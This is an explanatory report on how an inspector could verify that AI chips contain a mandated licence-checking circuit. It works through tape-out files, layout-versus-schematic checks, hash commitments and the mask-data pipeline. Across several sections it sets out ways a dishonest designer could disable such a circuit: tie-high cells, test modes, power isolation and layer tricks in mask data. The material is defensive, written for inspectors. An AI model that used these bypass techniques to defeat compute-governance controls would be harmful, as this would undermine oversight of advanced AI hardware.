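# Verifying AI Chips Through Tape-Out Data and Photomasks Before Fabrication

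## How a design file becomes photomasks and chips

Factories print computer chips one layer at a time. A machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a photomask (or mask, or reticle), to print a layer of the circuit onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The most advanced factories reflect the light off the mask instead. A chip has many layers, and each needs its own mask, sometimes several. The mask patterns come from a computer file containing the designer's drawing of the whole circuit. Engineers call the release of that file to the factory "tape-out".

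Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would require every advanced AI chip to contain a particular circuit, called a mandated mechanism here. The circuit might stop the chip unless it holds a valid licence, or help to confirm which country the chip is in. An inspector, acting for a regulator or the parties to an agreement, would check compliance. One way to do this is to examine the design file and the masks before the factory prints any wafers. People who write about AI governance have mostly asked for design reviews, monitoring inside factories and tests on sampled chips, and have written little about masks, so much of the case for this early check has to come from ordinary semiconductor practice.

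### From circuit to layout file

Few companies design leading AI chips, and fewer can manufacture them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, name Nvidia as the main designer and the Taiwanese firm TSMC as the main manufacturer. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design.

Engineers begin a design by writing code, in a language such as SystemVerilog, that describes what data moves between the chip's registers (its smallest memory cells) on each tick of the clock. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software, estimates that only 20 to 30 per cent of the code in most modern chips is custom, and that the rest consists of ready-made blocks licensed from firms such as Arm and Synopsys. A security block could easily be one of these, so the chip's designer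 may not have written the part the inspector cares about most.

Once tests show that the code works as intended, the team freezes it. Any later change must go through a formal engineering change order (ECO). Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of ready-drawn cells. For TSMC's 2 nm process, one of the newest, Wong and colleagues put the library at tens of thousands of cells. A netlist is still fairly easy to reason about, because an engineer can start at one gate and follow a signal through the gates it feeds to wherever it ends up.

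Other software then gives every gate a position on the die, the rectangle of silicon that will become the chip, and routes wires between the gates. The result is the layout file, a many-gigabyte drawing of every layer of the chip in one of two standard formats, GDSII (which dates from 1978) or OASIS. Labels are optional, and a connection between two gates is a set of shapes that touch, so nobody can find a licence checker in a layout file by reading it. Before releasing the file, the designer runs a long series of checks, including one that reconstructs a netlist from the shapes and compares it with the intended netlist. The designer then sends the file to the foundry. This step is called "tape-out" because the file used to travel on reels of magnetic tape.

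The foundry converts this file into instructions for the machine that writes masks, a step called mask data preparation. In doing so, it deliberately distorts many shapes so that they come out on the wafer as the designer drew them, a technique called optical proximity correction (OPC). A mask shop, which may belong to the foundry or to an outside supplier, then makes the masks.

| Stage | What exists | Who holds it |
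|---|---|---|
| Code and netlist | A description of the circuit's logic | The design company, and suppliers of licensed blocks for their own parts |
| Layout file | Every shape on every layer | The design company and, after tape-out, the foundry |
| Mask data | Corrected shapes and writing instructions | The foundry and the mask shop |
| Masks | One patterned plate or more per layer | The foundry, once the mask shop delivers them |
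| Wafers | Many copies of the die | The foundry |
| Packaged chips | One or more dies, tested and configured | Packaging and test firms, then the design company and its customers |

Knowledge of the chip is therefore split between the design company and the foundry. The design company knows what the circuit is for, but according to Wong and colleagues, even a foundry's closest customers never see its manufacturing recipe. The foundry needs only the shapes, so an inspector who goes there alone gets the geometry without an explanation of it. The designer can explain it, but an inspector who relies on the designer alone has to trust that the foundry received the same design.

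### One mask set, one circuit

A chip's lowest layers, called the base layers, form the transistors, and the metal layers above them form the wiring. The bottom metal layers connect transistors inside individual gates, the middle ones connect gates to each other, and the thick ones at the top distribute power and the clock signal. Wong and colleagues count about 10 metal layers in a cheap phone chip and 19 in a high-performance AI processor. The distinction between base and metal layers matters to an inspector because changing the wiring alone can change what a circuit does. Designers scatter spare gates across the die so that they can later fix a logic bug by wiring some of them in, which requires new masks for only a few metal layers and none for the base layers.

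The layer count also gives a minimum for the number of masks. Each metal layer needs at least one mask for its wires, and each gap between two metal layers needs another for the vertical connectors, so nineteen metal layers need at least 37 masks (19 plus 18). The base layers need their own masks, and where a pattern is too fine for one exposure, the foundry splits the layer across two or more masks. A leading-edge AI chip must therefore need more than forty masks, and probably many more. This estimate comes from counting layers, not from a foundry's published total for a 3 nm or 2 nm process. All the masks for one version of a chip make up a mask set, and an advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars.

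The lithography machine exposes a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, moves along, and exposes the same pattern again until it has covered the wafer. The largest AI dies nearly fill that rectangle. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 80 such rectangles, but fewer fit because the wafer is round. Foundries commonly process wafers in lots of 25, so a lot holds somewhat fewer than 2,000 of these very large dies. All of them have the same circuit, since the masks do not change from one exposure to the next. Masks are useful to an inspector mainly because whatever is true of the wiring on one approved mask set is true, manufacturing defects aside, of every die the foundry prints from it.

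Fabricating the wafers takes between eight weeks and four months, based on the ranges in Wong et al. A packaging firm then cuts the wafers into dies and seals the dies in packages, and test equipment checks every chip.

Some properties of a chip are set after printing, so inspecting the masks doesn't reveal them. After testing, manufacturers "fuse off" defective cores, meaning that they disable them permanently and sell the chip as a lesser model. They also load firmware and install secret keys. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon says his company puts a cryptographic key into each device at the factory, which customers can later use to prove where the device came from. Anything that differs from chip to chip has to be added after printing, because identical masks print identical dies.

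A single product can need more than one mask set, because each distinct die design needs its own masks. AMD's MI455X accelerator has 12 logic dies in a single package, some made on a 2 nm process and others on a 3 nm process. Intel's Ponte Vecchio had 47 active dies made on five processes.

### A licence-checking block

A security block that checks licences is one example. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, bases its plan on a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware is valid and up to date and, where the rules require it, that the chip has a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If a check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. O'Gara and colleagues describe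 much the same idea, which they call offline licensing.

Stripped down, the block needs four parts:

- a read-only memory whose contents the masks fix, with the first code that the chip runs and the public key of whoever issues licences;
- a circuit that uses this key to check the issuer's digital signature on a licence;
- a counter that runs down as the licence expires;
- an enable signal, a wire that runs to the chip's compute cores and without which they do no work.

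A real design would be more complicated. It would also need a separate identity for each chip, added after printing, so that one licence could not unlock a thousand chips.

CNAS notes that current AI chips already have some of the needed components, and estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to produce a version secure enough to rely on. Whether a mechanism requires a new circuit depends on what it must withstand. O'Gara and colleagues point out that firmware or driver changes could provide some mechanisms by using chips' existing security features. If a firmware update could satisfy a mandate, a mask inspector could confirm at most that those features were present.

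### Whether any law requires one

As of early December 2026, American law did not require a circuit of this kind, and the bill that came closest to requiring one, the Chip Security Act, had not yet passed. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The original version would have made the Commerce Department require location verification in advanced chips before export, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed people who said that, in the first days of December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed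 agreed to include the Act in the final defence package with minimal changes. Congress had not released the package's text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

Even so, it looks unlikely to add a new circuit to any chip's masks. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House defence bill in June, is the best available guide to the wording. It would make Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips within a year of enactment, but it defines the term very broadly. The definition includes periodic audits at the customer's site and periodic attestations from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The technical option is ping-based location verification, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because signals have a maximum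 speed, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be.

The June text also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. A licence-checking block comes very close to a kill switch. The text likewise does not direct Commerce to mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, or to apply the mechanism requirements to a company that only fabricates chips. These exclusions are not prohibitions, so on a literal reading Commerce might keep some discretion. The text also allows Commerce to require "enhanced" mechanisms later. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, estimates from similar deadlines in the March version that the enhanced requirements might not bind anyone until about four years after enactment.

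Industry seems to be moving toward software. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's people told him privately that the company could implement them. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require cloud customers outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. A licence-checking block in the masks is still a proposal, and a regime for inspecting it would need a stronger law than this one or an international agreement.

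### What the inspector has to establish

If such a law existed, the inspector would first want to check that the block is present, meaning that the layout has its four parts and the read-only memory contains the right code and public key. A wrong key is as bad as a missing block, since whoever holds the matching private key could issue licences to themselves.

Finding the security block in a design shows little if the chip can run without it. In the example, that depends on the enable signal. The cell libraries that designers use include "tie-high" cells, which hold a wire permanently at the value 1. If someone disconnects the enable signal from the security block and connects it to a tie-high cell, the block is still complete, but the compute cores run without a licence. The two chips may differ by only a few shapes on one or two metal layers. A less visible route is the test circuitry in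 every large chip, which lets engineers load values directly into internal registers. If a test mode stayed available after sale, an owner might be able to use it to force the enable signal on. The inspector therefore has to trace everything that can drive that signal and, in a package with many dies, check whether the compute cores on all of them depend on it.

The inspector must still establish that every chip made comes from the approved version, called the reference design here. Wong and colleagues write that the first silicon, which engineers label A0, rarely goes into production, and that several revisions, called steppings, usually follow, each from partly or wholly new masks. Intel's delayed Sapphire Rapids processor went as far as a stepping labelled E5. One product can therefore have several legitimate mask sets, and approval of one does not cover the next. A dishonest manufacturer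 could also order an alternate mask set, an undeclared full or partial set that prints a version without the working mechanism. The resulting chips could look the same from the outside and carry the same product name.

An inspector can check the tape-out file and masks before fabrication or test a sample of finished chips afterward. One careful examination before fabrication covers every die that the approved masks will ever print. It also finds faults while they can still be fixed by correcting the file, without a second mask set and months of delay. However, it requires access to some of the most closely guarded data in the industry. Testing finished chips provides evidence of what the factory really made, whatever masks it used. But each chip is direct evidence only about itself, its wiring is buried under many layers of metal, and the rest of its lot may have been sold by the time anyone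 finds a bad one. Checking masks early is the stronger method as long as all the chips come from the masks the inspector saw, so its reliability depends heavily on how hard it would be to print chips from an undeclared set.

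## Checking the tape-out file for the mandated mechanism

Nobody can read a circuit straight from a layout file, so the check has to start with the code the engineers wrote. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that remote location checks require manufactured chips to contain the correct mechanisms. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small licence-checking circuits across each chip, and calls for audits of the final design and the physical layout. The steps of such an audit have to come mostly from the checks that chip companies already run to catch their own mistakes.

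### Fixing the reference design

The inspector first reads the source code of the security block and of everything its outputs control. If the designer licensed the block, the code may have arrived encrypted, and the inspector will need the supplier's cooperation as well as the designer's. After approving the code, the inspector has to show that the netlist matches the code and that the layout matches the netlist. Chip companies have a standard comparison for each step.

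Equivalence checking compares the code with the netlist. Software pairs up the registers in the two versions, then searches for an input that makes the logic feeding a pair produce different outputs. If it proves that no such input exists for any pair, the two versions behave the same on every possible input. Simulation can't establish this, because logic with 64 inputs has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, input combinations. *Design for Assurance* (2023), a study of malicious circuits in licensed blocks, treats some comparison of this kind as necessary because a netlist may behave differently in simulation from the code behind it.

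The inspector should read the checker's assumptions before its result. Software adds much of the test circuitry after the engineers have written the code, so they usually set the checker to assume that test mode is off. A clean result then covers only normal operation, and the checker would pass a design whose test mode forces the enable signal on. Engineers also tend to have the checker skip memories and compare only the wires going in and out, so it does not examine the contents of the read-only memory.

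To check the layout against the netlist, the inspector relies on layout-versus-schematic comparison (LVS), which designers already run before tape-out. The software finds transistors by looking for overlapping shapes. Koranne and Garg's patent, *Canonical signature generation for layout design data*, gives the rule as "gate=diff AND poly", meaning that a transistor gate exists wherever a shape on the polysilicon layer crosses a shape on the diffusion layer. The newest processes use other materials, but the principle is the same. The software then follows touching shapes from each transistor through the wiring and checks that the resulting connections match the netlist. Text labels in the file give it starting points. *Securing your silicon*, written by Khalaf for the software vendor Siemens, describes altered labels as a common source of cryptic errors at this stage. LVS can also treat a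 block as a sealed box and check only its pins, so the inspector needs a list of the blocks treated this way.

Both comparisons check each stage of the design only against the stage before it, so a designer who deletes the licence check from the code and regenerates everything still gets clean reports at every stage. The inspector therefore has to rerun both comparisons from the approved code, using rule files from the foundry. The layout that passes becomes the reference design.

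### Committing to it

The inspector needs to recognise this layout months later, preferably without keeping a copy, since few designers would agree to that. A cryptographic hash function makes this possible by turning a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string. The designer hands over the hash as a commitment on the day of approval, and anyone who later has the file can recompute the hash and see whether it matches.

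A hash of a layout file's raw bytes is close to useless. *Layout-database file control* (Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault, 2018) explains that GDSII lets software list the cells in any order and that the file includes its creation date, so opening a layout and saving it unchanged is enough to change the hash. Chip engineers routinely have to work around this. A build script in the SkyWater PDK (2021), an open design kit, clears the timestamps from its layout files, presumably so that repeated builds of the same design produce identical files.

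Removing the dates doesn't solve the problem, because the same chip geometry can be described in many ways. A polygon is a list of corners that can start at any corner and run in either direction, so one rectangle can be written in eight ways. A wire can be a path with a width, a single polygon or a row of trapezoids. Paris (2023) notes in *Six reasons why you need better cross-platform validation of OASIS layout database* that different design programs often write the same layout as different OASIS files.

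The inspector therefore has to put the geometry into a standard form before hashing it. One workable procedure is as follows:

1. Expand the nested cells, so that every shape has a definite place on the die.
2. On each layer, merge shapes that touch or overlap, and keep only the outlines.
3. Drop any corner that lies on a straight edge, then list the rest from a fixed starting corner in a fixed direction.
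4. Sort the outlines by position and hash the result.

Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault, who work for the software firm XYALIS, propose a signature of this kind and say it would be the same for a GDSII file and its OASIS translation. *DÉJÀ VU* (Koranne, 2015) describes another hash that doesn't depend on the order of the shapes, how software has cut them up or how many corners it used. An inspection regime could adopt either approach but would have to specify the procedure exactly, because a different rounding rule would change every hash.

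Another drawback of a single hash for the whole chip is that if it fails to match, the inspector can't tell which of the billions of shapes changed. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault instead divide the layout by layer and into rectangular windows, and hash each piece separately. A Merkle tree keeps this detail and still produces one short commitment. It hashes the piece hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single hash is left, called the root, which changes if any piece changes.

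The tree also lets someone prove that one piece belongs to the approved whole without showing the others. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives an example with seven entries. To check the first entry, a verifier hashes it and combines the result with the hash of its neighbour, then the hash that covers the next two entries, then the hash that covers the last three. If the final hash equals the root, the entry is in the tree. The verifier needs only those three other hashes and doesn't see the other six entries.

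For a chip, each layer would get a branch, and each block or window on that layer would get a leaf. Suppose a die measures 25 by 32 millimetres, the file has 60 relevant layers, and each window is one millimetre square. Each layer then has 800 windows, and the tree has 48,000 leaves. Proving that a given window on a given layer belongs to the approved design takes at most 16 hashes (10 within the layer's branch and 6 above it), or 512 bytes. If a later revision changes only some metal layers, the base-layer branches keep their hashes, which will help the inspector re-check the design.

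Each leaf of the commitment should include its layer and position, so that nobody can swap two pieces, and a random number that the designer keeps. Without the random number, anyone who guessed a window's contents could confirm the guess by hashing it. The designer could also show the inspector one file and send the foundry another. Laurie and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in certificate logs, where a dishonest log operator can show different clients different versions of the log. To guard against a switched file, the foundry should compute the root from the file it received and sign that root.

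### Finding the mechanism in the submitted file

If the root of the submitted file equals the root of the reference design, the inspector doesn't need to search the file for the mechanism. This works only if the inspector has examined the entire chip once. A less intrusive regime might approve just the security block and leave the rest of the design with the company. The inspector would then have to find that block in an unfamiliar layout.

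Searching for cells by name doesn't work because, as Koranne and Garg note, companies often rename them for innocent reasons, such as following a house style or hiding who their suppliers are. Another patent, *Methods and devices for independent evaluation of cell integrity, changes and origin* (Chapman and Grebinski, 2012), describes software that searches by content. The software puts each cell into a standard form, computes a hash for each layer, and compares the hashes with those of an approved library. If all of a cell's hashes match those of a library cell with a different name, the cell has been renamed. If only some match, somebody has probably modified it. According to the patent, a design may have 40,000 unique cells at release, which is a small number for a computer to compare.

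Once the inspector has found the block, geometric subtraction is the most direct test of whether anyone has altered it. Software lays the approved block over the submitted one and keeps only the areas that just one of them covers. This is the XOR operation again, applied to shapes instead of bits, and an empty result means the two are identical. The test requires both files and is slow over a whole chip. Koranne and Garg point out that it also becomes awkward if the designer has rotated or flipped the block, and they warn that someone could insert a stray layer to stop the comparison. An inspector can deal with these two problems by trying every permitted orientation and comparing one layer at a time.

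Commercial tools already do much of this. Khalaf describes a Siemens product that finds every copy of a block in the final layout, whatever its name, and compares each one with the original. She writes that the usual design-rule checks miss many alterations because the altered shapes still obey the foundry's rules. Her examples are accidents in which automatic tools add filler metal inside a block or run a wire through it. This is a vendor's account of its own product and gives no figures for how often the product misses something, but the comparison is simple enough that the claim is believable. A person must judge differences in the upper metal layers, since designers may legitimately route other wires over a block.

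This check assumes a hard block, which the supplier delivers as finished geometry, so every copy has the same shapes. Suppliers also sell soft blocks, which are code. Each designer's software turns the code into a different arrangement of gates, so the inspector can't usefully subtract a reference and has to compare the logic instead. A law that required a hard block would make inspection much easier, but someone would have to draw and approve a version for every manufacturing process.

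Tamper resistance can also make the mechanism harder to check. Petrie wants many small security circuits (under 40,000 transistors each) in several designs, and possibly several layouts of the same design, on one chip. He also wants their transistors right next to the logic they control, so that an attacker who edits the chip risks breaking it. An inspector would then need a reference for each variant, and a circuit tightly interleaved with its surroundings has no clean boundary to subtract along. Thousands of identical hard blocks would be a reasonable compromise, since the search tools can count the copies.

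#### Tags and fingerprints

Foundries have a quicker way to learn which licensed blocks, known as "IP", a chip contains. In the industry's standard tagging scheme, the supplier puts text in the layout file giving the vendor, product and version. TSMC (2001) announced that it had become the first manufacturer to read these tags, which it extracted from a dedicated layer while scanning the file to make masks. It could then warn a customer about an outdated block before any masks were made. *Soft IP Tagging* (2013), from the standards body Accellera, extended the scheme to blocks that suppliers deliver as code.

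The standard describes the tracking mechanism, which is meant for honest users, as "not secure". *Bill Martin* (Aycinena, 2013) contains a letter in which Martin, an executive at a chip-design software company, explained that deleting a few lines of source text removes a tag completely. Worse for an inspector, a designer can remove the block and leave the tag in place, because the tag is text and no transistor depends on it. Accellera's web page *Intellectual Property (IP) Tagging Working Group* lists the group that wrote the standard as inactive, so a secure version doesn't seem to be on the way.

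Fingerprints are somewhat better, because software computes them from the block's own files. Silvaco's *System and Method for IP Fingerprinting and IP DNA Analysis* describes a commercial version that stores a 75-byte fingerprint, based on SHA-256, for each file. Its report lists the blocks detected in a chip, the confidence of each detection, and any files that someone has modified or left out. Silvaco says a supplier can audit a customer this way without seeing the design. But the customer runs the scan, so the supplier has to trust that the customer scanned the files that went to the foundry. Tags and fingerprints can catch mistakes, such as an old version of the security block, but the inspector needs the geometry to catch deliberate evasion.

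### Code in the masks and cells from the foundry

The security block's read-only memory is worth checking separately. In a mask-programmed memory, each bit depends on whether a shape, often a tiny vertical connector, is present at a particular spot. Petrie would fix the public key this way because writing it into each chip after manufacturing allows accidental or deliberate misconfiguration.

The memory is also easy to overlook. Equivalence checking commonly skips it. LVS compares the memory's transistors with a netlist, but the program that generated the memory usually produced both the layout and the netlist from the same file of ones and zeros, so a wrong key in that file still gives a perfect match. The inspector therefore has to read each bit from the shape or gap at its position in the layout, convert positions to addresses (the physical order usually differs from the logical order)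 and compare the result with the approved code and key. A boot program of 64 kilobytes has 524,288 bits, and changing one of them might turn "stop if the signature is invalid" into "continue". Some chips also have a patch facility, in which fuses redirect the processor from a faulty line of ROM to a replacement. If the fuses can redirect it away from the licence check, approving the ROM does not ensure that the check will run.

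The inspector also has to check that the file is complete. Cell libraries and memories often belong to the foundry or to a supplier that won't release their inner geometry. The designer then works with outlines that show only the size and the pins, and the foundry merges in the real cells after tape-out. In such a file the ROM could be an empty rectangle. Subtraction and LVS couldn't check its contents, and the hashes wouldn't cover the geometry the foundry adds later.

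The inspector therefore has to examine and hash the merged file, which probably means working at the foundry. The merged file may still change, however. Tech Design Forum's *Fast, accurate layout merging for SoC flows* describes software that can replace a single block after the full-chip merge without re-exporting the rest. A team could use it to fix a late error or to replace an approved block, so the inspector has to hash the file after the last merge. The foundry then changes the data to prepare it for the mask writer, and those changes need a separate check.

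### Testing the connection

The inspector now knows that the right block, with the right code, is in the file, but not whether the rest of the chip depends on it. If it doesn't, an owner could run only workloads that use ungated parts of the chip, which Petrie calls "execution bypass". He proposes auditing the layout to ensure that every path for computing or routing data passes through several security blocks.

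The test starts from the netlist that the LVS software extracted from the merged layout, because this netlist describes the circuit the foundry would print. The inspector picks a compute core and traces backwards from the input that enables it, through every gate that can influence that input. The trace should reach the security block's output but no tie-high cell, fuse or test register that could hold the input on by itself.

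A wire that reaches the right place may still have no effect. Suppose the enable signal feeds an OR gate whose other input is permanently 1. An inspector tracing the wire would find an unbroken path from the security block to the core, but the core runs whatever the block does. The inspector must therefore also prove how the circuit behaves. Let e be the enable signal and v the signal that marks a core's results as valid. Whenever e = 0, v must become 0 within a fixed number of clock cycles, for all values of every other input, including the test pins. A formal verification tool either proves this property or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that breaks it. Such a proof would be impractical for a whole AI chip at once. But the cores are mostly copies of one design, so the inspector can prove the property for one of them, use cell digests to confirm that the others are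 identical, and trace the enable wire to each.

The inspector also needs to check the security block's power and clock. Chips save energy by switching off power to idle areas, and isolation cells then hold those areas' outputs at a fixed 0 or 1. If the security block can lose power while the cores keep theirs, and those cells hold the enable signal at 1, switching off the block unlocks the chip. The clock matters because the licence expires only if the counter keeps running, so an owner who could stop the counter's clock without stopping the cores would have a licence that never expired. Petrie's scheme avoids part of this problem by counting operations instead of time. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on, adds to it when it receives a valid licence, and subtracts one for each operation it permits. The inspector would then check that a core cannot perform an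 operation without triggering the subtraction.

Petrie's security blocks would also do some of the chip's essential work, such as routing data packets, so an attacker with a finished chip would have no single enable wire to cut and hold at 1. This protects much less against a dishonest designer, who can replace the whole block with an ordinary switch before tape-out. The connection test detects that replacement only if the inspector checks that every such switch on the chip belongs to an approved block.

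The test doesn't work on a single layout if the security block is on a different die in the same package. The enable signal then enters the compute die through a pin, and nothing in that die's file determines what will drive the pin. The inspector would need the package's wiring plan and the layouts of both dies.

### A worked example

Suppose the 25 by 32 millimetre die from before, with an area of 800 mm², has 80 billion transistors, the figure Petrie cites for Nvidia's H100. That is 100 million transistors per square millimetre. Suppose also that the law requires a hard security block of 1 by 2 millimetres. The block takes up 0.25 per cent of the die and has room for about 200 million transistors, or 5,000 of Petrie's small circuits, which is plenty for a processor, its memory and the licence-checking logic. If the designer aligns the block to fill exactly two of the one-millimetre windows,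 120 of the chip's 48,000 leaves (two windows on 60 layers) describe it.

The file might arrive in one of three versions. In the compliant version, the block is there and the cores depend on it. In the second, the designer has filled the block's 2 mm² with extra cache memory but left the tag in the file. In the third, the block is intact, but the designer has cut the enable wire just outside it and connected the cores' side of the wire to a tie-high cell.

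| Check | Compliant file | Block missing | Block present but unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP tag | Found | Found | Found |
| XOR against the approved block | No difference | Differences across the 2 mm² | No difference |
| LVS against the designer's own altered netlist | Match | Match | Match |
| LVS against the reference netlist | Match | Mismatch of up to 200 million transistors | Mismatch on one connection |
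| Hashes against the reference design | All 48,000 match | Around 120 differ, plus some nearby | Perhaps two to five differ |
| Connection test | Cores stop when the enable signal is 0 | No security block to trace back to | Cores run regardless |

The tag doesn't help in any of the three cases. XOR catches the missing block at once but misses the cut wire, which lies outside the block's boundary. With a full reference design, the hashes catch both faults, and for the cut wire they also narrow the search to a region of a few square millimetres. If the inspector has approved only the block, there is no reference netlist or set of hashes for the rest of the chip, and the connection test is the only check in the table that catches the cut wire.

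The choice between approving a whole design and approving only a block matters more than the choice of software. Approving the whole design requires one deep examination, after which comparing files takes little work. Approving only the block keeps more of the design private at first, but the inspector has to extract a netlist and trace the enable signal in every file, which exposes much of the design anyway.

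### Searching for a bypass that nobody declared

A careful cheat might avoid the tie-high cell and instead add logic that turns on the enable signal after the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. Random testing would almost never hit that number, and the extra gates could pass for ordinary control logic. Hardware researchers call such additions Trojans. The proof described above would expose one if the inspector states the property correctly and the tool can finish. *Design for Assurance* applies the same idea to licensed blocks on programmable chips. Its method extracts properties from a block and tries to prove them with Yosys, an open-source tool. When a proof fails, the method simulates the counterexample to trigger the malicious behaviour.

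Proofs take a lot of work, so it helps to know which parts of a design to check. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, argue that Trojans written into source code leave patterns of gates and signal flow in the netlist that are still recognisable after optimisation. Their method searches for these patterns with hand-written rules and doesn't need an approved copy of the design for comparison. It scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 on the infected designs from a 2025 contest. Those designs are older than the method, so the score doesn't measure how well it would find Trojans designed to evade its rules. A bypass for a licence check might also look more like a debugging feature than like the contest's Trojans.

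In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) survey the use of large language models at each stage of verification: listing what a design must protect, identifying possible attacks, planning tests, writing properties for formal tools and suggesting repairs. They consider test planning one of the most practical uses for now, because people can review a plan. They are more cautious about generated properties, which are useful only if they compile, run correctly and meaningfully constrain the design. Invented or wrong output remains a central concern in the work they cover, and they insist that simulation and formal proof back up whatever a model produces.

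Hasan and colleagues' own demonstration is close to the problem an inspector would face. They ran an automated workflow on the module of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator, that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The workflow identified a possible weakness, that the module accepts every request without checking whether the sender has permission, and wrote tests for it. In simulation, 30 of the 31 requests reached the units behind the module, and the other went to an address with nothing at it. The researchers limit their conclusion to that module, since other parts of a chip might block unauthorised requests before they reach it.

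A compute path that runs without permission is the same kind of fault, so a model might well help an inspector decide where to look for one. But the workflow had readable source code for a single public module, with signal names intact. A netlist extracted from a merged layout has tens of billions of transistors and no names except any labels the designer left in.

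## Checking the data that writes the masks

After the inspector approves a layout, the foundry changes the file before it reaches the mask writer, a machine that draws a pattern on a blank plate with beams of electrons. According to NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper from an American defence-industry association, this step lets customers deliver designs in a standard format without knowing the factory's details. NDIA also warns that an attacker could copy the design at this stage, alter it, and try to get the altered version made into masks. Using an independent mask shop wouldn't solve the problem, because the shop starts from data that the foundry has already changed.

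### From approved layout to mask data

One change is fill, the small, unconnected pieces of metal that software adds to the emptier areas of each layer. The factory polishes each layer flat before building the next, and polishing works evenly only if metal covers a similar share of every area. Fill is harmless to the logic as long as it touches nothing, but a piece that touched two wires would connect them, so the inspector should repeat LVS after fill is added, using a rule file that counts fill as metal.

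Software also combines several drawn layers into each mask. Design & Reuse's *Mebes Data Verification*, by three engineers at the chipmaker Freescale, describes an example in which software merges five drawn layers, subtracts a sixth and adds four more. A designer could cheat by drawing the enable wire intact on one of the five merged layers and cutting it with a small shape on the subtracted layer. A shape on one of the added layers could then connect the cores' side of the cut to a power wire. If the LVS rule file ignored the subtracted layer and that added layer, LVS would pass the design, so the inspector has to confirm that LVS and the mask software combine layers in the same way.

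A foundry may split the wires of a dense layer across several masks, in which case overlaying the masks restores the layer. In self-aligned patterning, however, the foundry deposits a thin film along the sides of a printed line, removes the line, and uses the remaining film as the pattern for the wires. A separate cut mask sets where the wires end. As a result, the mask shapes look little like the wires, and one extra or missing shape on the cut mask can break a wire or join two.

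The shapes also have to change because neither printing nor etching is exact. *How to make lithography patterns print* (De Bisschop, 2015), a review by a researcher at the Belgian research centre imec, describes how software corrects for this. Etching changes the size of the printed shapes, so the software first works out what the light should print for the etched result to match the drawing, a step called retargeting. OPC then finds a mask shape that will print the new target, and adds thin bars, too narrow to print themselves, that make nearby shapes print more reliably.

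*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OPC as a loop. Software divides each outline into short segments and predicts what the current mask would print. It measures how far each printed edge falls from its target, moves the segments to reduce the error, and rejects any move that would make the mask impossible to manufacture. In one of the paper's procedures, the loop runs 16 times. Inverse lithography instead treats the whole mask as an optimisation problem and produces curved shapes, and it typically takes about ten times as much computing.

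Mask making introduces its own errors, and Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), of Samsung and the software firm Synopsys, correct for them in their procedure for curved masks. The last step is fracturing, in which software cuts the shapes into the rectangles and trapezoids that many mask writers accept. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026), a guide to the same process for quantum chips, explains that software also writes a job deck, a set of control files that specify the pattern for each mask and settings such as exposure dose. An inspector has to check the job deck too, because it could point to a pattern file other than the approved one.

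Mask data files are very large. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, Aki Fujimura, head of the mask-software firm D2S, says the industry can now handle files of 5 terabytes. If 20 of a chip's masks needed files that big, the total would be 100 terabytes. Curved shapes make the files larger when software has to approximate them with short straight lines. Newer formats avoid this by storing the curves directly.

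### Why a direct comparison fails

After these changes, none of the hashes in the layout's commitment match anything in the mask data. Geometric subtraction (XOR) also fails. Even after software corrects for the different format, precision and scale (mask patterns are usually four times larger than the printed ones) and combines the drawn layers by the foundry's rules, XOR leaves a sliver along nearly every edge that OPC has moved. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test layouts had 1.6 billion polygons in 22 mm², or about 73 million per square millimetre. At that density, one layer of the 800 mm² example die would have 58 billion polygons, and the few shapes that make up a bypass would be lost among the slivers.

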